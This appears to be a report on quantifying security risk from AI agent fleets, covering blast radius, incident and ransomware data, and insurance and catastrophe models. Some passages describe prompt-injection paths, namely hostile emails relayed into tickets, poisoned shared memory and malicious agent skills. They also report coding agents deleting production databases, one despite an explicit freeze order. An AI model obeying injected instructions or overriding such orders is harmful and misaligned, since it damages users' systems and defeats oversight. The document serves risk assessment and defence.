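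Permissions that an agent rarely uses closely resemble a bank borrower's unused credit line. A borrower in trouble often draws on the line before defaulting, so a bank that counts only the current debt will underestimate its potential loss. Regulators therefore have banks count part of each unused line as expected exposure. Nagaraj and Lee propose the same adjustment for agents, to cover dormant permissions, tools the agent seldom calls and ways of gaining further privileges. Adding these to the nominal blast radius estimates the effective blast radius.

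Even an agent's user may not know what the agent can reach. Willison asked a Claude coding agent to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, then left the computer. The agent opened the page in a window of his ordinary Firefox browser, although he had not told it to use browser automation. It did this to complete its task, but an attacker who had taken control of it could have looked for the same way into the browser, and perhaps into websites where Willison was logged in.

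An agent can also increase an attacker's reach by passing instructions to a more powerful one. In the fleet from earlier, each support agent can do $100,000 of damage and the operations agent $5.1 million. If an attacker who controls a support agent has a 10 percent chance of gaining control of the operations agent too, the support agent's expected damage is:

$100,000 + 0.10 × $5.1 million = $610,000

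The attacker may not need to plan this. Suppose the support agent copies customers' emails into tickets and the operations agent reads them. An attacker who sends a hostile instruction in bulk could then reach the operations agent without knowing it exists. Shared memory can have the same effect. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe an agent that stores one researcher's methods in a knowledge base and later reveals them to a colleague. They argue that the threats to agents "are not independent", because untrusted text can steer both the tools an agent uses and what it remembers.

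Stepping stones force an assessor to decide where to record the extra risk. Suppose an outside attacker directly compromises each of the ten agents with a probability of 0.02 a year. The assessor can add the onward damage to each support agent's blast radius, or add the onward attacks to the operations agent's likelihood. With nine support agents, that likelihood becomes 0.02 + 9 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.038, ignoring the rare years in which several agents fall separately. Either method gives the same total:

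| Where the assessor records the onward risk | p, operations agent | Damage, each support agent | Fleet's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.02 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| In the support agents' damage | 0.02 | $610,000 | $211,800 |
| In the operations agent's likelihood | 0.038 | $100,000 | $211,800 |
| In both | 0.038 | $610,000 | $303,600 |

Recording the risk in both the likelihood and blast radius estimates counts it twice. This can easily happen if one team estimates blast radius by tracing what each agent can reach, while another estimates likelihood by tracing who can reach each agent.

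The choice also determines whether likelihood and damage appear correlated, even though the fleet and its attackers stay the same. If the assessor adds the onward risk to damage, all ten agents have the same likelihood, so multiplying the averages gives the correct $211,800. If the assessor adds it to likelihood, the most damaging agent also becomes the most likely to be compromised, and multiplying the averages gives only $130,800. A reported correlation between p and B therefore means little unless the assessor says whether B is nominal or effective.

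The same method works for longer chains. If the operations agent can start a release pipeline, the assessor first adds the pipeline's expected damage to the operations agent's, then uses that larger figure for the support agents. The sum may count the same loss more than once when control can pass in a circle or several routes lead to the same system. In those cases, the assessor has to work out the chance that an attacker reaches each system by any route and count its damage once.

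The 10 percent in the example is invented, and a company would have to test its own connections to find the real figure. If it could reduce that chance to 1 percent, perhaps by checking each proposed change against a separate approval record, every support agent's expected damage would fall to $151,000 and the fleet's expected loss to about $129,000. If it instead halved the likelihood that an outside attacker compromises each support agent, the fleet's expected loss would be about $157,000. An assessor who used nominal blast radius would see no benefit in weakening the connection, because every agent would keep its permissions and no support agent would become harder to compromise.

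## What incident data say about who is attacked

Large companies suffer more security incidents per company than small ones, but they also have more computers, accounts and staff for attackers to reach. Most incident records cannot show whether attackers prefer large companies or just have more ways into them. Leaked messages show that some ransomware groups look up a company's revenue when choosing victims, while many other criminals start from whatever access they can get. For AI agents, the public record is too limited to show whether attackers prefer powerful agents. Researchers could study this with decoy agents that differ only in how much power they appear to have.

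### Incidents by company size

The broadest figures come from Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. Companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue have the most incidents in total, because there are so many of them. Relative to the number of companies, the largest ones have far more:

| Annual revenue | Incident rate, 2009 (average = 1) | Incident rate, 2024 (average = 1) | Chance of at least one incident a year (median = 1) |
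|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10M | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10M to $100M | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100M to $1B | 17 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1B to $10B | 110 | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10B to $100B | 530 | 77 | 2.49 |
| More than $100B | 3,600 | 620 | 3.46 |

Cyentia's figures, including the 620, make sense if each is a group's share of incidents divided by its share of companies. Cyentia describes the 620 as the number of incidents divided by the number of companies, but that can't be right, because twenty such companies would then account for more than the 12,000 or so incidents on record for a whole year.

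Between the $10M–$100M group and the $10B–$100B group, revenue rises about a thousandfold and the 2024 incident rate rises 37-fold. The rate grows roughly as revenue to the power 0.52, down from 0.84 in 2009. The yearly chances in the last column give a power of only 0.19. Much of the gap between 0.52 and 0.19 is probably because Cyentia used all companies for the incident rates but only companies in the incident database for the yearly chances. The database leaves out the many small firms that have never had a public incident.

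If companies behaved like agents and revenue measured blast radius, these powers would be targeting exponents. In the ten-agent fleet with 0.2 compromises a year, an exponent of 0.19 gives an expected loss of about $210,000, and 0.52 gives about $482,000, more than twice as much, although both exponents come from the same database. Multiplying the averages gives $120,000.

Revenue is also a poor measure of damage. Between the $100M–$1B group and the $1B–$10B group, revenue rises tenfold, but the median reported loss rises only 3.9-fold and the 95th-percentile loss 5.0-fold. The incident rate rises 4.4-fold, so it grows roughly in proportion to losses, with an exponent close to 1.

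None of this shows that attackers *prefer* large companies. If attackers picked computers at random, and a company's number of computers were proportional to its revenue, the incident rate would also be proportional to revenue, giving an exponent of 1. The exponent of 0.52 is well below that. Large companies may have fewer computers per dollar of revenue, or they may attract more attacks and stop more of them.

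The trend over time is ambiguous in the same way. Cyentia finds that the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for smaller companies since 2008 but has fallen for those above $100 billion. Its summary puts the fall at half, and its main text at a third. Cyentia suggests that criminals may have turned to easier targets in larger numbers, or that big companies' security budgets have paid off, but says the cause cannot be determined from the data. If the budgets explain the fall, a large company that cut its defences would soon lose the benefit.

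The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), a blog post from a US Treasury office, seems to offer more direct evidence, though it relies on modelled scores for thousands of firms from the ratings company CyberCube. Exposure to attack rises with revenue in all eight sectors, which the post attributes to attackers pursuing valuable targets. If the model assumes that larger firms are more attractive, however, the pattern only reflects that assumption. The security scores are more informative about defences. They are lowest for firms with revenue between $1 million and $10 million and highest for the largest institutions, so a comparison of successful attacks alone could easily miss attackers' interest in large firms.

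Insurance claims are better evidence of damage than of targeting. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims, 98 percent of them from companies with revenue under $2 billion. Only 0.7 percent of these companies' claims reached $5 million, compared with 24 percent of claims from larger companies. The larger companies made 2 percent of the claims but accounted for 51 percent of the costs, according to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*, which reports figures from the accounting firm RSM. Their average claim therefore cost about 51 times as much as a smaller company's. Estimating how often each group makes claims would also require the number of insured companies in each.

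### How ransomware groups choose victims

Most companies hit by ransomware are not very large, even though ransomware groups lock or steal data and demand payment, which gives them a reason to care about a victim's revenue. *Who Gets Hit*, the security company Black Kite's analysis of 13,336 ransomware incidents in North America and Europe from January 2023 to June 2026, finds that 73 percent hit companies with revenue between $10 million and $1 billion. About 40 percent hit companies with revenue between $10 million and $50 million.

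Black Kite calls mid-sized companies the segment that attackers return to, but it doesn't compare the number of victims with the number of companies of each size. Müller and Yannikos (2026), in *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, criticise earlier research for a similar omission. Studies consistently find that the United States has the most ransomware victims, for example, but it also has the world's largest economy. Müller and Yannikos therefore compare each country's share of victims with its share of economic output.

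Their data also show that a few groups determine the pattern. The 15 most active of 325 ransomware groups wrote more than half of the 27,629 posts collected from the websites where the groups name their victims. If police break up one or two of these groups, the typical victim can change even though the companies have not. In 2024, when police disrupted the LockBit and Clop groups, Black Kite's count of victims with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion fell from 126 to 70, while its count of those with revenue between $10 million and $50 million rose from 1,171 to 1,391.

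Leaked chats from leading ransomware groups give better evidence of choice. In *How do Ransomware Groups Choose their Targets?*, Kashchuk, Moore and Gandal (2026) found direct evidence in these chats that some groups choose victims by their revenue and the technology they use. They also linked 5,190 incidents by 151 groups to the victims' software. Some groups concentrated on particular technologies and revenue levels, while others had victims much like the overall population. A single exponent for all attackers would therefore average over groups that behave very differently.

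*Black Basta Leak*, by the intelligence company KELA, examines the leaked chats of the group Black Basta. In them, KELA found links to the profiles of at least 368 companies on ZoomInfo, a business directory that lists details such as revenue. Only about 42 of those companies (11 percent) later turned up as confirmed victims. Black Basta may have rejected the others as too poor, failed to get in, or accepted payment before naming them. These 326 companies could show a lot about what the group wanted, but an analyst with only a list of victims would never see them.

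KELA tracked more than 600 Black Basta victims, so the chats link to the profiles of at most 7 percent of them. The group may have looked up the rest elsewhere or not at all.

ITPro's *Large US businesses are hackers' ideal ransomware targets* reports older research on advertisements by criminals seeking to buy access to company networks from other criminals. The minimum revenue these buyers asked for averaged $100 million. Black Kite's more recent figures suggest that attackers often target companies with much lower revenue.

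In *「どれにしようかな?」* (2026; roughly, "Which one shall I pick?"), the security company Sophos argues that most ransomware attacks involve no choice of target at the start. It describes criminals who begin with stolen passwords, malware sent in bulk or unpatched systems, and who select victims, if at all, only after getting in. Some inexperienced attackers learn whose network they are in only after they have stolen the data. Sophos also points out that ransomware seldom hits banks, which have plenty of money and a strong reason to pay, and credits the security that regulators require of them. This could equally mean that criminals try often and fail, or that they have learned not to try.

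If attackers choose which agents to exploit after getting in, an assessor should record the risk differently. Suppose attackers take control of 100 agents at random, ten of which are powerful, and steal from all ten but from only nine of the other 90. The powerful agents then account for 10 of the 19 thefts, even though they were no more likely to be compromised. The attackers' preference affects the average damage per compromise, because taking control of a powerful agent always leads to theft, while taking control of another agent does so one time in ten. Removing permissions from a powerful agent could still prevent more damage than an assessor expects, because attackers who get in might then leave it alone.

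### Phishing and software flaws

Ransomware records mostly cover successful attacks, but email providers can also see the attempts. Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020), in *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, analysed 1.2 billion hostile emails that Gmail's filters caught between April and August 2020. They compared users who received at least one such email in a week with users who received none.

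The odds of being targeted (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 5.2 times as high for users whose details had appeared in an earlier data breach as for other users. They were also 5.2 times as high for the most active users as for inactive ones. These were the biggest differences, and they had little to do with wealth. Breaches give criminals lists of addresses, and the researchers suspect that active users leave more traces online.

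The study had only rough indicators of wealth, with mixed results. People who used only a mobile phone, who may be poorer on average, had 0.8 times the odds of being attacked of people with several kinds of device. People aged 55 to 64 had 1.6 times the odds of those aged 18 to 24. But the Democratic Republic of Congo had the highest average odds of any country, at 2.6 times those of the United States, though the figure varied widely from week to week. The study covers consumer accounts during the COVID-19 pandemic, so its results don't rule out that attackers choose business targets by value.

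An agent with a published email address may likewise attract more attacks than a more powerful one that outsiders cannot find. Simoiu and colleagues also found that users with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, had 1.3 times the odds of being targeted. If the people attackers target more also protect themselves better, a count of hijacked accounts will understate how often attackers target them.

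Research on software flaws tests whether attackers choose the *method* that can do the most harm. The US government's database of known flaws gives each one a severity score that reflects both how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it allows. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) used a case-control design to check these scores against Symantec's records of real attacks. They concluded that fixing flaws simply because they have high scores reduces risk negligibly.

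Attackers' habit of reusing tools helps explain this. Allodi and Etalle describe a worldwide record in which attackers had used fewer than twenty flaws before the software's makers could fix them. Attackers used two of those flaws in a combined two million attacks, and used the others around 100,000 times less often. When so many attacks rely on one or two exploits, whether a company becomes a victim in a given year may depend mostly on whether it runs the software they target.

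These studies are old, and a severity score describes a flaw, not what a particular company would lose. The studies are good evidence against assuming that the most damaging attack is also the most common, but much weaker evidence about which company an attacker would choose when the same method works on several.

### What attackers have done to agents

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens gave Drift, a sales chat agent sold by Salesloft, access to those accounts, so the attackers didn't need to fool the model behind the agent. They searched the data for more passwords and keys, which they could use to break into other systems.

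Drift's access clearly made it valuable to the attackers. But the theft is weak evidence that they compared individual companies' agents, because they reached hundreds of customers at once through one supplier. A company could have become a victim simply because it had connected Drift to Salesforce, whatever its records were worth.

Adversa AI's June 2026 report on production agents describes another confirmed case. Criminals put malicious add-ons, called skills, in a marketplace for agents that operate a whole computer. Users installed them hundreds of thousands of times, and the criminals stole large sums of money. A skill has the agent's full access to the user's machine as soon as it is installed, so the criminals had good reason to choose this class of agent. Within the class, however, users became victims by installing the skills, not because the criminals picked them.

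Adversa AI also reports that attackers have exploited flaws in platforms for building automated workflows. These platforms store the keys to many connected apps, so breaking into one platform can expose all of its connected apps. That makes the platforms attractive targets, but Adversa AI doesn't say whether the attackers chose them for that reason or because the flaws were easy to find and exploit.

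According to Adversa AI, confirmed incidents cluster in the supply chain of connectors, marketplaces, software packages and platforms that agents depend on. The Drift theft fits this pattern because it began with a supplier's keys. Attacks that use hostile instructions to make an agent act harmfully were still mostly laboratory demonstrations. So when attackers did reach agents, they often gained control of many at once instead of choosing the most powerful one.

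The clustering may partly reflect what investigators can see. Anyone can examine a malicious add-on in a public marketplace, and a theft from one supplier can produce hundreds of victims who share information. A hostile email that makes one agent send out one file may leave no obvious trace. Adversa AI notes that many agents act under their user's identity, so the log shows the user sending the file. Most browser agents also don't send activity records to the company's security monitoring. Adversa AI warns buyers to treat an agent with no known incidents as unexamined, and calls the laboratory attacks a forecast.

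It also claims that how an agent entered a company predicts the risk of compromise better than any property of the agent's model, but it publishes no compromise rates to test this against.

Insurers do not have the missing data either. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to price insurance for agents in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, but say that there are no histories of settled claims for AI agents yet. They use simulated customers, records of agents doing coding tasks and a database of 10,037 conventional security incidents. The real losses they cite are accidents, such as coding agents that deleted production databases or wiped users' home directories. Adversa AI's clearest example of a real loss from a coding agent is also an accident, in which an agent deleted a production database despite an explicit order to freeze changes.

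Accidents help an assessor estimate how much damage an agent can do. They provide no information about whom attackers target, and they may understate the damage an attacker would do.

### Why the records mislead

Larger losses are more likely to become public. Cyentia's main database comes from an insurance data company, which compiles incidents from court cases, company filings and similar records. Cyentia compared this database with incidents that an AI system found in news coverage. For 2024, the median loss was $950,000 in the database and $28.5 million in the news, 30 times as much. Much of what the public knows about agent incidents comes from news reports and security companies, so it probably leans heavily towards large losses too.

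Legal duties to report incidents also differ. Cyentia thinks the public sector's incident rate is high because its disclosure rules are stricter than those for private companies. It also suspects that some incidents at subsidiaries are recorded under the parent company's name, which would make the parent look like a more frequent target.

Uneven detection can make attackers seem selective when they are not. Suppose all ten agents in the earlier fleet are equally likely to be compromised, and the company detects every compromise of the operations agent but only one in five compromises of a support agent. The operations agent will then account for 36 percent of recorded compromises but only 10 percent of actual ones. Fitting the power rule to these records would give a targeting exponent of 0.41 instead of zero.

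Defences can have the opposite effect. When extra controls bring the operations agent's likelihood of compromise down to that of the other agents, even a complete record of compromises gives an exponent of zero, however strongly attackers prefer that agent. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct either error. The analyst needs to know how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how many successes the company misses.

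### Estimating the exponent from attempts

A company could start with its own logs. Suppose the number of attempts on an agent is proportional to its damage B raised to the power t, and the chance that an attempt succeeds falls as B to the power d. The targeting exponent for compromises is then:

a = t − d

To estimate t, the company would count the hostile messages sent to each agent, including failed attacks, and compare the counts with the damage each agent could do. It should adjust the counts for how many outside sources each agent reads and how easily outsiders can find the agent. It could estimate d by sending identical test attacks to every agent.

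Apparent damage is a better guide than actual damage to why attackers choose an agent, but the expected loss depends on the actual damage.

Even with these adjustments, a company with ten agents would struggle to separate the effect of potential damage from everything else that differs between them. Decoy agents avoid much of that problem. They have no real customers or money and connect only to fake systems, so hostile instructions cause no loss and the researcher can record every one.

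Suppose a researcher creates 200 fictional online shops with identical support agents. At random, half of the shops advertise instant refunds of up to $500, and the other half advertise refunds of up to $50,000. Over a year, the first group receives 40 attempts and the second 120. Attempts rise threefold when apparent damage rises a hundredfold, so:

t = ln(120 ÷ 40) ÷ ln(50,000 ÷ 500) = 0.24

If every attempt were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent would run from about 0.16 to 0.32. For the ten-agent fleet, with all agents equally easy to breach and 0.2 compromises a year, an exponent of 0.24 gives an expected loss of about $241,000. The ends of the interval give $193,000 and $298,000, both well above the $120,000 from multiplying the averages. These estimates depend on the relationship found between $500 and $50,000 also holding for agents that can lose millions.

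But attempts are rarely independent. In Simoiu and colleagues' data, a tenth of phishing campaigns accounted for 76 percent of phishing emails. If the decoys' 160 attempts came from 16 campaigns, four against the first group and twelve against the second, the interval for t would widen to between −0.01 and 0.48. The fleet's expected loss could then be from about $118,000 to $447,000. To tell whether attackers cared about the refund limit, the researcher would need many more campaigns; more messages from the same attackers would barely help.

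The researcher should also count first messages separately from serious follow-up attacks, because a large number of first messages could hide a preference that appears only in the follow-ups. Some ransomware groups look up a company's revenue, so a second experiment could vary the company's apparent size while keeping the refund limit the same.

Skilled attackers may notice that a decoy shop has no real customers and leave, and these may be the attackers who choose their targets most carefully. The experiment would also miss thieves who never contact the agent, like those who used Drift's tokens. To study them, a researcher could connect decoy accounts to the same suppliers that real companies use and fill some with fake records that look more valuable than others. If thieves stole the supplier's keys, the researcher could see which accounts they opened first and where they tried to use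 the passwords they found.

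## What catastrophe models assume about independence

Insurers often price disasters for which they have almost no loss records, so they simulate those disasters. Their catastrophe models let one event damage thousands of properties at once. In models of natural disasters, a property's value and defences have no effect on where the event strikes. Insurers dropped that assumption for terrorism after 2001, but replaced it largely with expert judgements that are hard to check. A recent model for insuring AI agents links likelihood to damage, but does not include attackers who choose between customers.

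### From a simulated earthquake to a yearly loss

A catastrophe model starts with a list of possible events, such as earthquakes of different sizes, each with an estimated yearly frequency, and a list of insured properties with their locations and values. For each event, the model estimates the damage at every property. It then applies the terms of each policy, such as the deductible the owner pays first and the limit on what the insurer pays. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, call this last part the financial engine.

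Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses in one town, each with a $10,000 deductible, and the model contains only two earthquakes:

| Earthquake | Yearly frequency | Damage per house | Insurer pays per house | Insurer's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.02 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Severe | 0.004 | $120,000 | $110,000 | $110 million |

Multiplying each total by its frequency and adding the results gives an expected loss of $840,000 a year. Insurers also want to know how bad a year could get, so the model produces two curves. The occurrence curve gives the chance that a single event costs more than a given amount, and the aggregate curve gives the chance that all the year's events together do. For $30 million, the chances are about 0.40 and 0.42 percent. The second is higher because two moderate earthquakes in one year would cost $40 million.

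The insurer could also reach $840,000 by pricing each house separately at $840 a year. Catastrophe models exist largely to keep insurers from then treating the houses as independent. If this insurer did so, it would expect about 24 claims every year and a total rarely more than a few hundred thousand dollars from the average. In fact, it pays nothing in almost 98 percent of years and at least $20 million in the rest.

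Catastrophe models assume that earthquakes don't respond to what people build. They can still account for a correlation between danger and value. If the most expensive houses stand closest to the fault, the model uses their addresses to calculate their losses correctly. But when an owner strengthens a house, only the damage to that house changes. Earthquakes stay as frequent as before and don't shift toward weaker houses. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, Woo contrasts this with terrorism, where the most vulnerable of several prized targets may be the most likely to be attacked.

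### Number of claims and size of claim

For motor or home insurance, insurers usually skip the events and use a shorter formula:

Expected yearly loss = average number of claims × average size of a claim

Garrido, Genest and Schulz (2016), in *Generalized linear models for dependent frequency and severity of insurance claims*, point out that the assumption that claim frequency and severity are independent is often unwarranted. Claims for flooding and blocked sewers tend to be both frequent and large in badly affected neighbourhoods. By contrast, drivers who make several collision claims in a year have typically had minor accidents.

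Suppose an insurer receives one claim of size 1 in 95 percent of years and ten claims of size 10 in the other 5 percent. Its average yearly loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. The average number of claims is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, and the average claim size, weighting each year equally, is also 1.45. Multiplying the two gives 2.10, about a third of the true average loss, because the product leaves out the covariance between claim count and claim size.

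The insurer can correct the average by weighting each claim equally, rather than each year. A typical century has 95 claims of size 1 and 50 of size 10, so the average claim is 595 ÷ 145 = 4.10. Multiplying 4.10 by 1.45 claims a year gives 5.95 again.

Even with the average loss corrected, an insurer will underestimate how often the worst years occur if it simulates the number of claims and the size of each claim separately. A simulated year then loses 100 only when ten claims arrive and all ten happen to be large, which would occur about once in 840,000 years. The real insurer loses 100 once every 20 years. A catastrophe model avoids this problem because the same event determines both the number and size of claims, but the modeler still has to include the bad event. Ten years of records have a 60 percent chance of containing no bad year, in which case they would suggest a yearly loss of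 1.

Garrido and colleagues' model keeps the convenience of multiplication but lets the average claim size depend on the number of claims N:

Average claim size = μ × exp(θN)

Each additional claim multiplies the average size by exp(θ), so a negative θ means that people who claim more often make smaller claims. If the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counting independent events, with mean ν, the expected loss is:

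ν × μ × exp(ν(exp(θ) − 1) + θ)

When θ is zero, the last factor is 1 and only the ordinary product remains.

Garrido and colleagues fitted the model to collision claims at a large Canadian car insurer. Customers with one claim in a year received C$4,757 on average, those with two received C$4,121 per claim, and those with three received C$3,600 per claim. The estimate of θ was −0.14, so each extra claim reduced the average size by about 13 percent. But allowing for dependence also raised μ, the size the formula would give a customer with no claims, by nearly as much. It changed expected losses by only 0.1 percent on average. The link was weak, and only 311 of the 18,895 yearly records with a claim had more than one.

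In the same data, recording a claim size of zero for customers without claims creates a misleading correlation between the number and size of claims. The correlation was 0.68 with those zeros included and −0.02 among customers with at least one claim. A company would make the same mistake if it entered zero damage for every agent that nobody had compromised. Compromises and damage would then appear strongly linked even if attackers chose agents at random.

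### Terrorism models after 2001

According to Woo, supply and demand rather than calculations of risk set the price of terrorism insurance before September 2001. The attacks that month cost insurers more than $30 billion, and Mitchell and Silke write that no model had accounted for how much value was concentrated in Manhattan.

John Major, of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, was among the first to explain why hurricane models are unsuitable for terrorism. Insurance Journal (2002) quoted him as saying, "Storms will not change course after you build a seawall," whereas terrorists change their targets and methods in response to defences. *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* (Major, 2002) proposed borrowing game theory and search theory from wartime operations research.

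Woo, who worked for the modelling company Risk Management Solutions (RMS), turned this into a formula for al-Qaeda's choice of target. Experts would rank cities and types of building by their attractiveness, considering symbolic value, publicity, name recognition in the Middle East and the loss an attack would cause. Each step down the ranking divides a target's "utility" to the attacker by a constant factor. Woo also assumed that attackers randomise their choices so that changes in defence don't hurt them. This requires the following product to be equal for every target:

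Chance of attack × utility × reduction in the attacker's chance of success from a little more defence

A defender then gains nothing by moving guards from one target to another. Woo further assumed that extra defence achieves less at the most valuable targets, which already have several layers of it, and that its effect falls as utility to the power λ. It follows that:

Chance of attack ∝ utility^(λ − 1)

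This has the same form as the rule behind the targeting exponent, but uses the attacker's utility instead of the owner's loss. If one target has ten times the utility of another, attackers choose it ten times as often when λ is 2, equally often when λ is 1, and about a third as often when λ is 0.5. The exponent therefore depends on how well extra security works at valuable targets, and improving that security could change it. Woo gives no value for λ and expects analysts to estimate the final parameters from data and, where data are sparse, from expert judgement.

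Woo also dropped the assumption that attacks are independent over time. After a major attack, governments tighten security and terrorists may wait for it to relax. Suppose they succeed an average of u times a year while security is relaxed and never while it is strict, and strict security relaxes at a rate of v a year. The long-run frequency of successful attacks is then uv ÷ (u + v). With u = 1 and v = 0.5, it is one attack every three years. Keeping security strict for an average of four years after each attack, instead of two, reduces this to one every five years.

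### Target lists as assumptions about attackers

Commercial models apply these ideas using lists of targets. When RMS launched its model, Insurance Journal (2002) reported that insurers should concentrate on about 1,500 targets. Mitchell and Silke compare the three models that insurers commonly used by 2021. RMS's had about 7,000 targets in major cities. Touchstone had about 300,000, all in the United States, and Sunstone had about 1.3 million worldwide.

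The length of a model's target list affects how strongly the model assumes attackers prefer valuable targets. RMS includes a site only if an attack there would do great damage and have a high symbolic impact, so every other site has no chance of being the intended target. Sunstone also includes small council offices and rural railway stations. Suppose a model expects one attack a year on a station and spreads it evenly over its list. If the list has ten large stations that would each cost the insurer $80 million and 90 small ones that would each cost $1 million, the expected loss is $8.9 million. Adding another 100 small stations cuts the expected loss to $4.95 million, even though the threat has not changed. Sunstone weights tiers of target differently, which can offset this effect, but Mitchell and Silke confirm that shifting its list away from expensive city centres can lower the losses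 it estimates.

One model can also link likelihood and damage in opposite directions. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) uses a version of RMS's model in which 89 percent of attacks would hit the ten highest-ranked cities. But the model also makes attacks less likely if they need more skill, labour, time and money, as many of the most destructive ones do. Likelihood therefore tends to rise with damage when an analyst compares places, but fall when they compare weapons.

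### When one building adds guards

In *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002) examined whether attackers' shift to less fortified targets justified government intervention in the terrorism insurance market. RMS's model can represent this shift because it estimates the overall chance of an attack separately from the relative likelihood that each target is attacked.

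For example, suppose the chance of an attack on one of two buildings is 1 percent a year. Building A is three times as likely a target as building B, and an attack would cost $400 million at A or $100 million at B. The expected annual losses are $3 million at A and $250,000 at B. A's owner then hires guards, which makes the two buildings equally likely targets. If the overall chance of an attack stays at 1 percent, A's expected loss falls to $2 million and B's doubles to $500,000. B's expected loss has risen by a quarter of the amount A's fell, and B's insurer would have to charge twice as much even though B's owner had changed nothing.

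In practice, hiring the guards would probably have changed nothing in the model. LaTourrette and Willis report that the model had a security setting for individual buildings, but that RMS mostly left it unused because the company lacked information. Nearly all targets of the same type had the same security level.

The overall chance of an attack was uncertain too. LaTourrette and Willis used the model to calculate the minimum reduction in terrorism losses that would justify the cost of stricter identity checks at US land borders. Under RMS's standard view of the threat, the estimated losses were $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how the analysts valued deaths and injuries, and the checks would have had to cut them by 7 to 13 percent. If the estimated losses were half as large, the required cut would rise to between 14 and 26 percent. The calculation cannot show whether the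 checks would achieve that reduction, or whether terrorists would choose another route.

Such models are hard to check against real attacks. Mitchell and Silke explain that incident records mostly cover attacks that succeeded to some degree, while governments keep many foiled plots secret. Experts fill the gap with judgement. Sunstone starts from past attacks, counting one from the last five years as 0.65 and one from five to ten years ago as 0.25. Experts can then adjust the result by up to 20 percent. If guards at stations drove attackers to shopping centres, Sunstone's estimates would reflect most of the change only after shopping centres had been attacked.

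Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, which owns Sunstone. Mitchell and Silke leave the comparison of modelled with actual losses to later research. They suspect that insurers find the models good enough partly because there have been few large losses since 2001. The small number of large losses does not show whether the models describe attackers correctly.

### Accumulation in cyber insurance

An insurer can draw a 250-metre ring around a building and add up the policies that one truck bomb might affect. Companies that run the same software may be on different continents, so a cyber insurer has to work out which of its customers' systems could fail together.

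Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies with ten agents each. Every agent has a 2 percent chance of compromise a year, and each compromise costs $100,000. The expected loss is $2 million however the compromises are grouped:

| Which agents fall together | Standard deviation of yearly loss | Chance of losing $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.44 million | Practically zero |
| All ten at one company | $1.4 million | 1 in 29,000 |
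| All 1,000 | $14 million | 1 in 50 |

A stolen administrator's password might produce the second row, where all of one company's agents are compromised together. That company has a strong reason to buy insurance, and the insurer can still spread the risk over many customers. A flaw in software that every customer uses might produce the third row, where all the customers are compromised together and signing up more of them doesn't spread the risk.

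Real portfolios mix ordinary losses with occasional shared ones. Xu and colleagues, whose work on insuring agents appeared earlier, describe such a mixture with a probability q that a shared failure occurs. As the number of policies grows, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy approaches:

√(q(1 − q)) × difference between the average loss in a shared failure and in an ordinary year

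Suppose q, the annual chance of a shared failure, is 2 percent, and the average loss per policy is $2,000 in an ordinary year and $100,000 in a shared failure. The overall average is then $3,960, and its standard deviation from year to year never falls below about $13,700, however many policies the insurer writes. An insurer with ten years of records would have an 82 percent chance of having seen only ordinary years. It would then estimate the average loss at $2,000, about half the true figure, and would have no evidence of accumulation in its claims history.

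### Insuring AI agents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of deployments. It also says that most insurance for agents is "silent", meaning that existing cyber and liability policies may cover the losses without mentioning agents or charging for them.

Insurers would normally start with limited cover and expand it as claims data accumulated. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work, because the length of the tasks agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that rate, claims from a year ago come from agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. They recommend substituting performance tests for some of the missing data, developing formal AI catastrophe scenarios, and excluding failures at model providers from policies until insurers can cover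 them. An exclusion would protect the insurer from the losses in the third row of the table, but its customers would then bear them. Performance tests would still not measure how often attackers target an agent.

Xu and colleagues build a pricing model that scores each action an agent takes by how irreversible it is, its blast radius, the uncertainty involved, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent caused it. The combined score helps determine both the chance of a claim and its size, so the two aren't independent in the model.

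In a simulation, this approach had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 when everyone who used the same product paid the same premium. Under the flat premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. The researchers generated the simulated losses from their own rules, so the small error is weak evidence of how well the method would predict real claims.

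The link between score and failure can change direction with the agent's job. Xu and colleagues found that in coding, a high score often indicates trouble. But a customer-service agent may fail because its rules prevent it from acting, and its score can then be low.

In either case, the researchers calibrate the model to how often tasks fail, not to which customers attackers would prefer. If thieves began to focus on financial companies, the model would underestimate those companies' claims until someone recalibrated it. Nagaraj and Lee similarly distinguish accidents, which strike a fleet at a time nobody chose, from deliberate attacks, in which the attacker chooses what the model treats as fixed.

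### Joining distributions with copulas

Statisticians often link two uncertain quantities with a copula, a function that describes how their ranks move together. To model the yearly losses of two companies, for example, an analyst first estimates the distribution of each company's losses separately, then uses a copula to calculate the chance that both have a bad year at once.

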